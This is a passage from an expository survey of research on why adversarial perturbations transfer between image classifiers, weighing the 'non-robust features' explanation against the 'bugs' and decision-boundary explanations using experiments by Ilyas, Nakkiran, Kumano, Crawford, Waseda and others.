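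Wallace's objection does show that the accuracy reveals little about what a perturbation is made of. In the made-up example with shared and private gradients, only a tenth of one network's gradient is shared, measured by squared length. A new network that learned exactly the direction of that whole gradient would still classify real photographs better than chance, as long as the shared tenth predicted the class and the rest were unrelated to the class. So the perturbations could be mostly adversarial bug and still train a new network quite well. The experiment can therefore be consistent with the very low single-source rates of 2016.

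### When learning from perturbations should work

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed a case simple enough to solve. A network with one hidden layer sorts images into two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. It trains for a very long time on $N$ images $x_n$ that are nearly at right angles to each other. An earlier theorem shows that its prediction for a new image $z$ is then the sign of

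$$f(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle = \langle w, z\rangle, \qquad w = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$$

with positive weights $\lambda_n$. In effect, every training image votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more the more closely it resembles $z$. To push $x_n$ towards an assigned label $t_n$ with a perturbation of length $\epsilon$, the attacker should use

$$\eta_n = \epsilon\, t_n \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

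This perturbation is a weighted sum of training images, added for one class and subtracted for the other, much like the shared direction that Charles and colleagues found for linear classifiers. It contains class information even if thousands of overlaid images look like noise.

Now a second network trains on the altered images with their assigned labels. Its prediction is the sign of

$$f_{\text{new}}(z) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{visible content, wrong labels}} + \underbrace{\epsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\|w\|}}_{\text{perturbations}}$$

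where $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's weights. The perturbation term always agrees with the original network. The second network therefore makes the same predictions as the original one wherever this term outweighs the visible content.

With random labels, the votes in the visible term mostly cancel. For a test image that resembles all the training images a little, the visible term shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the perturbation term shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 training images, the perturbation term would be about 100 times as large as the visible term, ignoring constants. This doesn't hold for test images that closely resemble a few training images but not the rest, because a few wrong labels can then decide the answer. The proof also assumes that the evidence in the original network's votes adds up instead of cancelling.

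Swapped labels are harder, because all the visible votes now push the wrong way. If the weights are equal and the classes are the same size, the formula becomes

$$f_{\text{new}}(z) = f(z)\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|} - \frac{1}{\sum_n \lambda_n}\Big)$$

The bracket is positive only if $\epsilon$ exceeds half the distance between the average images of the two classes. The perturbations in the CIFAR-10 experiment are probably not that large. Kumano and colleagues handle this case by also assuming, based on experiments, that ordinary classifiers rely on non-robust features. Their theory is therefore most complete for the random-label set, and depends on this extra assumption for the shifted-label set, where the experimental evidence is better.

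The same paper proves a version in which the perturbations are added to random noise instead of photographs. A noise image can't contain a horse in the background, yet a network trained on such images can still classify real ones. A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), gives results for data of any distribution, provided that the network's hidden layer is very wide. The 2024 theorem for nearly orthogonal images covers only two classes, so like the geometric theorems it can't explain why an image would end up in one wrong class out of many.

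*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives a competing explanation based on superposition, the overlap between internal directions that Stevinson and colleagues also used to explain transfer. They argue that an attack activates many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target, and that a new network can learn from the resulting perturbation because it combines circuits that are useful on real images.

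They offer this as one line in a table of possible explanations and did not test it by training a network on mislabelled images. In their experiments on small artificial models, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarially trained ResNet-18s also seemed to have less superposition, judging by an indirect measure. It is also unclear why training on mislabelled images would help a new network recognise real horses. If the perturbation that turns a frog into a "horse" consists of features unrelated to horses, the new network should learn to associate those features with "horse", and it is unclear why this would help with real horses unless its own features overlap in the same way.

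### Do the features help networks trained in other ways?

All the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained without labels. They tried three such training methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two distorted copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion training, it removes added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal numbers to measure how well it could predict the class from them.

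They used another method from Ilyas and colleagues instead of the random-label or shifted-label set. To make a "horse" image, this method starts with an unrelated photograph, say of a truck, and alters it slightly until the source model's last hidden layer responds much as it does to a real horse. Ilyas and colleagues had reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training on such images. Because the starting photograph is random, this set has the same loophole as the random-label set.

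Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieves on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio among the four training methods was 0.307. A method that normally reaches 80% would therefore reach about 25%, only a little better than chance. The worst ratio was 0.791 when they made the images with an adversarially trained source model, so that the changes were robust features that a person could see. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to ordinary training with labels, where they gave 18.7% accuracy, compared with 60.0% in contrastive learning.

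They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and aren't "real" features. That goes further than the results allow, because the comparison favours robust features from the start. A contrastive network trains without labels, so it never sees the "horse" label on a picture of a truck. Its training rewards it for describing whatever fills the picture, which is the truck in this case but the horse in the robust set. A pattern can also go with horses in real photographs whether or not a network trained without labels learns it.

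The result suggests that not every competent classifier uses these patterns. A classifier built on a contrastive network can be accurate without relying much on the features that a network trained with labels would use.

### From learning to transfer

In targeted transfer, the black-box model was trained on ordinary photographs, not mislabelled images. Those photographs also contain flippers and the other features people use to recognise objects, so the model may have learned to classify them without the speckle. A network can learn a pattern when nothing else is available, but it may not do so in normal training.

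Ilyas and colleagues tried to close this gap with five architectures. They trained each one on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50 and recorded its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of the same architectures. The architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often. At Nakkiran's suggestion, the team repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only the images classified as the target class, and found the same pattern. Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's non-transferring examples to the untargeted comparison, and these fell on the same trend line.

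Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across training methods. Untargeted adversarial examples transferred easily between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. So networks trained by methods that gain little from a supervised network's non-robust features are also hard to fool with that network's adversarial examples.

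All three attacks lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, but by different amounts. Attacking the contrastive objective lowered it from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler version, which only pushed the network's internal representation of the image away from that of the original, lowered it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification directly lowered it to 0.8%.

The feature explanation predicts this trend, but so does the boundary explanation, and five architectures are a small sample. An architecture whose decision boundaries tend to fall where a ResNet-50's do would learn to copy the ResNet-50's decisions more easily, and it would also be easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Any other similarity between the two networks could have both effects.

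The number of classes also matters. Both datasets that Ilyas and colleagues used have at most ten classes, and a network that errs at random among ten classes hits the target in one error out of nine. On the full ImageNet, the class information in the perturbations might be strong enough to train a new network but still too weak to make a black-box network classify aPhotograph of a pug as "sea lion". The relabelling experiment shows that the perturbations contain information about the target class that holds for new photographs. Testing whether this information makes targeted examples transfer would require varying it while keeping the source and black-box models fixed.

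## Perturbations that fool one model and not another

In 2019, Nakkiran attacked the same network in two ways, once with an ordinary attack and once with an extra loss term that discourages transfer. He then compared how often the images from each attack fooled newly trained networks.

### Attacking one network while ten others stay correct

An ordinary attack may pick up information about the target class without needing it. Nakkiran gives the example of turning a dog into a plane. Photographs of planes usually show blue sky, so the gradient towards "plane" probably makes the picture bluer, and other networks respond to blue as well. To prevent this, he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. With $f_i$ for these networks and $y$ for the true class, his attack minimises

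$$L\big(f_s(x'),\, t\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L\big(f_i(x'),\, y\big)$$

The attack minimizes a loss with two terms. The first is small when the source model classifies the image as a plane, and the second is small when the ten other networks still classify it as a dog. Making the picture bluer reduces the first term but increases the second, so the attack has to find changes that affect only the source model. The resulting images were then tested on a new ResNet-18 that the attack had not used.

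| Budget | Attack | Source model gives the target class | New model gives the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per colour value | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8/255 per colour value | With the extra term | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Length of 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Length of 2.5 | With the extra term | 99.3% | 1.7% |

This counts against the stronger version of the boundary explanation, which holds that close boundaries are enough for transfer whatever the perturbation consists of. Within each budget, the networks are the same kind and only the perturbation differs. A defender could fairly reply that boundaries are close on average and that a search through 3,072 colour values is bound to find a place where they disagree, but would then be conceding that the content of the perturbation affects transfer.

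Despite the results in the table, the non-transferring perturbations may still contain patterns of the target class. The attack could keep the ten networks correct by making the dog more dog-like while leaving some plane patterns in. Nakkiran therefore repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. With the budget of 8/255, a network trained on ordinary adversarial images classified 23.7% of real photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on the non-transferring images. The second network gave the shifted label for 75.9% of the photographs, so it had learned from the visible content.

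Even 2.5% leaves some doubt, because weak plane patterns might be present but outweighed by the visible dog. Random labels give a stricter test because the visible content no longer helps predict the label. Crawford and colleagues found that with random labels, accuracy fell from 62.0% for ordinary adversarial images to 11.3% for non-transferring ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With shifted labels, it fell from 33.4% to 7.8%. The non-transferring perturbations apparently contain almost nothing about the target class that a new network can learn.

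Nakkiran titled his comment "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", but Engstrom and colleagues welcomed it. They had already accepted that some adversarial examples could be bugs, and maintained that fixing those bugs won't make models robust. They also argued that his result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the images that no longer transferred.

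This is correct, and the experiment is the most direct support so far for the feature explanation. Its weakness is that the extra term penalises anything that makes the other ResNet-18s stop predicting the true class, whether or not it predicts a class in real photographs. If these networks also share a quirk unrelated to the data, the term would remove that too. The relabelling results show that class information disappeared along with transfer, but something else may also have disappeared.

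### How far the protection reaches

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* extends the idea to different architectures and to ImageNet, though only for untargeted attacks and with large perturbations of up to 32/255. An ordinary attack on ResNet-50 made VGG-16 misclassify 50.3% of ImageNet pictures. Including VGG-16 in the extra term reduced this to 0.6%, while using VGG-11 and VGG-19 instead reduced it only to 32.9%. The same substitution worked better on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the error rate from 74.8% to 20.0%.

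Whether a perturbation counts as a bug depends on which other networks it is tested on. Two close relatives of VGG-16 protected it only partly, while ten ResNet-18s protected an eleventh almost completely. A perturbation that doesn't fool VGG-11 or VGG-19 can still contain something that VGG-16 uses.

The same paper also describes a network trained to predict, from a perturbation alone, which of two other models it would fool. The four possible outcomes (both models, neither, only the first, or only the second) were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A single predictor for all classes was right on 75% to 79% of new perturbations, and separate predictors for each class were right on 91% to 92%. The perturbation evidently contains a good deal of information about which models it will fool.

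Katzir and Elovici computed 100 different perturbations for each of 1,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 100 networks. Untargeted transfer rates varied little among perturbations of the same digit, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 18 points over the whole collection. The choice of digit mattered far more than the choice of perturbation in this experiment, which seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 result. But all the perturbations came from one method that stays close to the source model's boundary and does not steer some perturbations towards shared patterns and others away from them. When an attacker does steer them, as in the CIFAR-10 test, the perturbation matters a great deal.

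### Why half of the ordinary examples transferred

A targeted success rate of 52.1% is surprisingly high for a plain ten-round attack on a single source model. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), a plain targeted attack on ImageNet succeeded only 0.3% to 0.6% of the time when transferred between DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, although it caused some kind of error 20% to 23% of the time.

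The difference is partly because all of Nakkiran's networks were ResNet-18s trained on the same photographs. Transfer between architectures is harder even on CIFAR-10. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked a ResNet-18 with perturbations of length 1.0, and a VGG-16 gave the target class for only 9% of the images that had fooled the ResNet-18. The shorter perturbations account for part of that gap. Length also helps explain the rise from 52.1% to 82.5% in the table above, because a perturbation capped at 8/255 can't be longer than about 1.7 on images of this size, while the other budget allowed 2.5.

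The other reason is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 the target class has to outscore nine others, compared with 999 on ImageNet. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), which is mainly about speech recognition, includes an experiment that isolates the effect of a more specific target. The attack tried to make a CIFAR-10 network rank its top $k$ classes in a chosen order, for example "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. Transfer was above 30% when only the top class mattered and fell as $k$ grew to nearly 10%, the score the paper gives for a random model. Success on the source model stayed above 95% throughout.

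The 52.1% figure therefore does not indicate how often a plain attack would work on a large commercial classifier. The drop to 0.8% is still informative because both figures come from the same setting.

### Where bugs can come from

Nakkiran designed an easy task to show that a network can have bugs even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The network has to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Some linear classifiers solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data, before its decision boundary had bent to fit the wrong labels,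 was robust.

Memorising noise is only one possible source. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, each input number is evidence for exactly one class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. Their networks have too few internal dimensions to keep the classes apart. For an attack from class $j$ to class $k$, the best change to an input belonging to class $i$ is proportional to

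$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the internal direction for class $i$. Inputs for a third class change too if their direction overlaps with the difference between the other two. Real attacks followed this formula closely, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, and did not change the right answer, which the researchers recomputed from the altered inputs. Much of such a perturbation has nothing to do with the target class, yet it can still transfer to networks with similar overlaps.

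### Counting bugs with four extra networks

Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs, without designing the attack to produce them. For each attacked network they trained four more with the same architecture and different starting weights, and averaged the four outputs. They then measured how much the perturbation changes this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical:

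$$\text{score} = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between real photographs of the two classes}}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four networks. Suppose this output typically differs by 0.8 between real frogs and real horses, and by 0.04 between an altered frog and the original. The score is then 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, so the perturbation barely changes the average output. A score near 1 means that the altered frog differs from the original about as much as a horse does.

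The table shows the share of successful targeted examples on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.10. The attacked networks are ResNet-50s trained in three ways, including sharpness-aware training, which is explained below.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
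| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, bugs make up most of the successes at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often needs a smaller perturbation than a feature does, and that attacks mostly use features once the budget is large enough. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, but the ordinary attack rarely produces them. With Nakkiran's extra term and a budget of 16/255, the researchers made non-transferring examples that fooled the attacked network 98.1% of the time.

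A high score also doesn't mean that a targeted attack transferred. If the four networks take the altered frog for a ship, the score is high even though the attack was aiming for "horse". This may be partly why almost no examples score below 0.10 at 8/255, while only 52.1% of those in the earlier test reached the target class on a new network at the same budget. (The two tests also used different architectures and numbers of rounds.)

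The larger problem is that the score assumes the link between features and transfer, so the table can't be evidence for it. The networks in each test also share one architecture, so a quirk shared by all ResNet-50s would count as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

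A check that doesn't rely on transfer, such as the relabelling experiment, does count as evidence. Crawford and colleagues added another such check. The attacked network was trained on photographs that had been randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and changed in colour, which encourages it to use patterns that survive these changes. A perturbation made of such patterns should survive the same changes.

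The test applied the random changes to targeted examples with perturbations of up to 16/255. Ordinary examples kept their target class in 95.1% of cases. Non-transferring ones kept it in 3.9%, and the attacked network returned to the true class in 85.7%. The test involves only the attacked network, so it is independent of the score.

However, it does less to decide between the two explanations. If the flat-region argument is right, an image in a narrow pocket of the target region should be easy to dislodge and transfer badly, whatever the perturbation consists of. The extra term may well push the attack into narrow pockets, because few places meet the requirement that eleven networks disagree. The relabelling result is harder to explain this way, because narrow pockets don't explain why a new network would learn nothing about real photographs.

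### Sharpness-aware training removes bugs

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the weights change slightly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(\theta + v,\, x,\, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has the same form as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), except that it perturbs the image instead of the weights. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust without reducing their ordinary accuracy, and argues that it does so by making them rely more on robust features.

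Crawford and colleagues found a different cause. Sharpness-aware training cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, it cut the share at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%. But if the method also made the network's features more robust, an attacker should need a larger perturbation to manipulate them.

To measure this, the researchers computed the attack's gradients on the four extra networks, so that the attack would use patterns the networks share. They then looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, it averaged about 3.3 levels out of 255 for both ordinary networks and those with sharpness-aware training, and about 13 for adversarially trained networks. These results suggest that sharpness-aware training protects against bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before.

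The measurement again counts anything the extra networks share as a feature. It does rule out the simplest version of the rival claim, under which more robust features should have raised the 3.3 figure. The extra networks had the same kind of training as the attacked one, so the result doesn't show whether examples computed on a sharpness-aware network would transfer better to ordinary networks.

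### When both models are wrong

A perturbation can also make a black-box model give a different wrong class from the source model's. Waseda and colleagues call this a "different mistake", and call it a "same mistake" when both models give the same wrong class. They counted both kinds on three datasets with ten classes each, using only images that both models had classified correctly before the attack.

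Most errors were same mistakes. Pairs of models that shared more errors of any kind also shared more same mistakes, with correlations above 0.99. Same mistakes were also more common between models whose boundaries were closer by Tramèr and colleagues' measure, with correlations stronger than −0.90. That measure depends only on where the true class ends, yet it predicts how often two models agree on a wrong class, so it supports the boundary explanation more than one might expect. But the models with the closest boundaries were mostly those with the same architecture, and such models probably also learn the most similar features.

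The two networks still made different mistakes in some cases, however similar they were. On STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs, a single-step targeted attack caused different mistakes in about 20% of cases even when the networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Even a network and an earlier version of itself sometimes made different mistakes.

On CIFAR-10, larger perturbations caused both models to make the same mistake more often, but different mistakes stayed about as common or increased. Shared boundaries alone would not predict this. Suppose the source model classifies an altered cat as "dog" and the black-box model classifies it as "frog". If the two models' class regions nearly coincided, this could only happen close to the border between "dog" and "frog". A larger perturbation should usually take the image farther from that border, so different mistakes should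 become rarer. Saying that the border lies in different places in the two models only restates the result.

Waseda and colleagues propose that the perturbation contains non-robust features of both classes, and that the models give them different weights. A proof in their appendix shows how much the weights can matter. In it, two classifiers use the same 1,000 features, each only slightly related to the right answer. Classifier A gives them weights that rise from 1 to 1,000, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both are over 99% accurate. If an attacker reverses the first 500 features, which A weights least and B weights most, A is still right about 93% of the time, but B is right only about 7% of the time.

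To test the idea on real networks, they designed an attack that adds the losses of two models to make the first classify an altered image of a cat as a dog and the second classify the same image as a frog. With ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, both models predicted their target classes for 95.4% of the images. The rate was 92.0% even for two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights.

The researchers then trained new networks on these images, using either the first model's targets or the second's as labels. Most learned to classify real photographs with either set of labels. A new VGG-16 reached 53.9% accuracy with the ResNet-18's targets and 71.0% with the VGG-16's. In two cases on CIFAR-10, a new ResNet-18 stayed at about 10% or 11%, which is no better than guessing. Those runs may have failed to train, because one of them used a VGG-16's targets, and a ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with targets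 from a nearly identical VGG-16.

This shows that one perturbation can contain learnable patterns of two classes. It is weaker evidence about cases where an ordinary attack causes models to make different mistakes, because this attack explicitly targeted both classes. The labels were also random, so the loophole that Goh found remains. Waseda and colleagues offer their account only as a possible explanation, and "the models weigh the features differently" could fit almost any disagreement unless somebody measures the weights separately.

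The account does predict that attacks on ensembles will favour patterns that many models weigh heavily. Adding a DenseNet-121 to the attack on ResNet-18 raised same mistakes by VGG-16 from 426 to 842 out of 5,000 images and reduced different mistakes from 250 to 216. The reduction is hard to interpret because the ensemble attack also failed much more often on ResNet-18. Among the images that did fool ResNet-18, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. But among VGG-16's errors on those images, the share of different mistakes fell from 37% to 20%, as the account predicts.

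In their test on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, when the two models made different mistakes after an untargeted single-step attack, both wrong answers tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer, such as two kinds of Boeing. Under targeted attacks, the models more often chose aircraft from different manufacturers. VGG-16 gave the same wrong class as ResNet-18 in only 6% to 10% of its errors, still well above the 1% expected by chance. Waseda and colleagues suspect that an attack aimed at an arbitrary class has to rely more on patterns that only the source model uses.

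## The perturbation without the image: what networks and people see in it

To learn what a perturbation contains, researchers have studied its effect on photographs and on newly trained networks. They have also shown the perturbation by itself to networks and to people. The feature explanation predicts that networks will tend to classify it as "sea lion" even without the pug, while the boundary explanation gives no reason to expect this.

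### When the photograph acts as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured whether the photograph or the perturbation has more influence on a network's output. They gave the network the photograph $a$, the perturbation $b$ and their sum $c = a + b$, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and the logits of each part. For two lists of logits $X$ and $Y$ with averages $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, it is

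$$r(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)(Y_i-\bar Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Y_i-\bar Y)^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with four classes:

| Class | Logits of the photograph | Logits of the perturbation | Logits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Sea lion | 6 | 8 | 12 |
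| Cab | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Teapot | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The photograph's logits differ from their average by 3, 1, −1 and −3, the perturbation's by −1, 3, −3 and 1, and the sum's by 0, 5, −5 and 0. The photograph's logits therefore have a correlation of 10/31.6 = 0.32 with the sum's, and the perturbation's have a correlation of 30/31.6 = 0.95, so the perturbation dominates.

To check the measure, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, added the two in each pair together, and gave the sums to the network VGG-19. In 445 cases, VGG-19 assigned the sum the same class as one of the two photographs. The correlations correctly identified that photograph 96% of the time.

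They then tested a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that works on many photographs. It targeted the class "sea lion" and changed no colour value by more than 10 levels. The logits of the altered photograph followed those of the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those of the original photograph. A person still sees the original photograph, but to VGG-19 it is like random noise added to the perturbation.

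The result was reversed for a perturbation computed on a single photograph, again with "sea lion" as the target. The photograph dominated, and the perturbation's own logits were only weakly related to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its photograph. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections use perturbations of this kind, so the result appears to contradict a prediction of the feature explanation.

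However, the correlation is a poor test of whether the perturbation raises one particular logit. Suppose the sea lion logit is 20 above the average both for the perturbation alone and for the sum. Suppose also the other 999 logits are unrelated between the two and have a standard deviation of 2. "Sea lion" then has by far the highest logit in both lists, but their correlation is only about 0.09, because one class has little weight among 1,000. A low correlation shows that the perturbation doesn't determine the whole list of logits, but a targeted attack doesn't need it to.

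If photographs act only as noise when combined with a universal perturbation, an attacker should be able to compute the perturbation from any set of photographs. The researchers tested this by replacing the ImageNet training photographs with three unrelated collections, two of everyday objects and one of places. Averaged over eight target classes, the targeted success rate on VGG-16 was 75.0% with ImageNet photographs and between 73.4% and 75.1% with the others. On ResNet-152, it was 66.3% with ImageNet photographs and fell only to 62.5% with the photographs of places. White images and random noise worked less well, so the training images apparently have to resemble photographs, though their subject hardly matters.

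These rates are for the network used to compute the perturbation. The researchers also tested the "sea lion" perturbations across all twenty ordered pairs of five networks. Targeted transfer worked well only between the two VGG networks, at 13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other. It was between 1% and 2% from ResNet-152 to each VGG network and below 0.4% in the other sixteen pairs. The same perturbations caused some kind of error 35% to 83% of the time.

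So a perturbation can make VGG-19 output "sea lion" for nearly any photograph and still almost never have that effect on ResNet-152. The "dominant features" in this experiment are specific to one network or one family of networks, whereas the feature explanation requires patterns that other networks use too. The attack may be part of the reason, since it didn't use random resizing, which greatly improved transfer for perturbations of single photographs. But a perturbation clearly needs more than success on many photographs to achieve targeted transfer.

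### Perturbations that work anywhere in one photograph

A weaker claim is that perturbations that work on more images also tend to transfer better between networks. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* tests this with perturbations computed on single photographs. The researchers computed two perturbations for each photograph on DenseNet-121, one with a plain attack and one with random resizing, gradient smoothing and momentum. They then added each perturbation to all the other photographs and counted how often DenseNet-121 output the target class. For every photograph, the perturbation from the second attack worked on more of the others than the one from the plain attack. The second attack also transfers better between networks.

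This comparison covers only two attacks, and random resizing might improve both properties for separate reasons. A better test would take many perturbations from the same attack and check whether those that work on more photographs also transfer to more networks.

The researchers' own attack, SU, is designed to get the benefit of many photographs from one. In each round, it cuts out a random piece covering a tenth of the photograph's area, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation to the piece and the whole photograph. It optimizes the perturbation so that the source model classifies both images as the target class. A further term in the loss makes the network's internal activations for the two images more alike, which should happen if the perturbation outweighs what the images show.

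With DenseNet-121 as the source model and cross-entropy as the loss, adding SU to the second attack raised the targeted success rate on ResNet-50 from 18.4% to 39.4%. With the logit loss, it rose from 43.7% to 50.2%. Most of the gain seems to come from the activation term. Averaged over all the pairs of networks, the cropped pieces alone raised the rate only from 9.8% to 10.9%, while adding the activation term took it to 15.6%. (The gain over ODI mentioned earlier came from adding SU to ODI, not from SU alone.)

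Where the pieces came from made little difference. SU's success rate on ResNet-50 was 33.0% when it took them only from the centre of the photograph, where the object usually is, and 33.6% when it took them only from the corners. With random noise instead of the pieces, the rate was 3.1%. Like the experiment with unrelated photographs, these results suggest that the perturbation has to stand out against natural backgrounds, whatever they show.

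Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024) continue this line of work in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, reporting that simply rescaling the image greatly improves targeted transfer. They claim results comparable to those of methods that learn from large collections of photographs.

The feature explanation fits these results well, but the perturbation may simply move the image deeper into the target region, as with other input transformations.

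### Other networks classify the perturbation alone

The experiment that comes closest to the prediction at the start of this section is in a paper on an attack called M3D. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, amplified their perturbations and gave them to networks without the photographs. (The first author is Anqi Zhao; Zhengyu Zhao led the work on the logit loss.)

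M3D trains a generator, which is a network that takes a photograph and outputs an altered version within the usual budget of 16/255. The generator trains against two source models of the same design, and the two sides take turns:

1. The generator changes its weights so that both source models give its images the target class and their outputs agree.
2. The source models change their weights so that their outputs for the generator's images differ as much as possible, while they still classify ordinary photographs correctly.

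The generator can't rely on a quirk of either source model for long, because both models keep changing in whatever ways ordinary photographs allow.

The researchers used ten target classes for the perturbation test. The table shows how often the black-box model predicted the target class. TTP is the earlier generator method that Zhengyu Zhao's team compared with the logit attack.

| Source model → black-box model | TTP, perturbation alone | M3D, perturbation alone | M3D, with the photograph |
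|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 9.4% | 28.2% | 80.5% |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 19.4% | 42.5% | 93.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 16.2% | 31.6% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 25.0% | 45.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 34.0% | 53.7% | 95.4% |

These rates need to be compared with how networks classify images that contain nothing to recognise. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gave four ImageNet networks 1,000 images of random noise. VGG-16 classified 98.9% of them as "doormat", and DenseNet-121 classified 93.6% as "prayer rug". Each network evidently has a default class for such images. If a perturbation's target class happens to be that default, the network will assign the perturbation to the target class even if it recognises nothing in it.

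With ten target classes, a network that gave the same answer for every perturbation would match the target at most 10% of the time on average. All the M3D rates are well above that, but TTP's two rates with VGG-19 as the source model are not. M3D's perturbations therefore contain something that networks of other designs associate with the target class. The stronger version of the boundary explanation gives no reason to expect this.

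The result supports "semantics" in the sense of patterns that predict the class in real photographs. It can't rule out the explanation based on overlaps in the networks' internal representations, because those overlaps could also raise the sea lion logit when the pug is absent.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary attacks. The generator learned from about 50,000 photographs, which should favour patterns that work on many of them. A smoothing filter then removed fine detail from its output, which favours coarse patterns. A ResNet-50 that relied more on shape than on texture, because it was trained on artistically altered photographs, still gave M3D's target class in 65.4% of cases, compared with 30.2% for TTP. A perturbation computed on one photograph may have much less effect without that photograph.

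### A bound based on agreement

Anqi Zhao and colleagues justify M3D with a theorem that doesn't mention the content of the perturbation. Let $e(h, h')$ be the share of adversarial images to which two classifiers give different classes, and let $t$ be an imaginary classifier that calls every image a sea lion. If the black-box model doesn't output "sea lion" for an image, then either the source model doesn't either, or the two models disagree. This gives

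$$e(f_b, t) \;\le\; e(f_s, t) + e(f_s, f_b) \;\le\; e(f_s, t) + \sup_{h,\,h' \in H} e(h, h')$$

where $H$ is the set of all classifiers that do the ordinary task well. (The full theorem has another small term because the researchers measure the errors on a limited number of images.) The last step replaces the disagreement with the black-box model, which the attacker can't measure, with the worst disagreement between any two good classifiers. If the source model outputs "sea lion" for 98% of the images, and no two good classifiers disagree on more than 20%, the black-box model must output "sea lion" for at least 78%.

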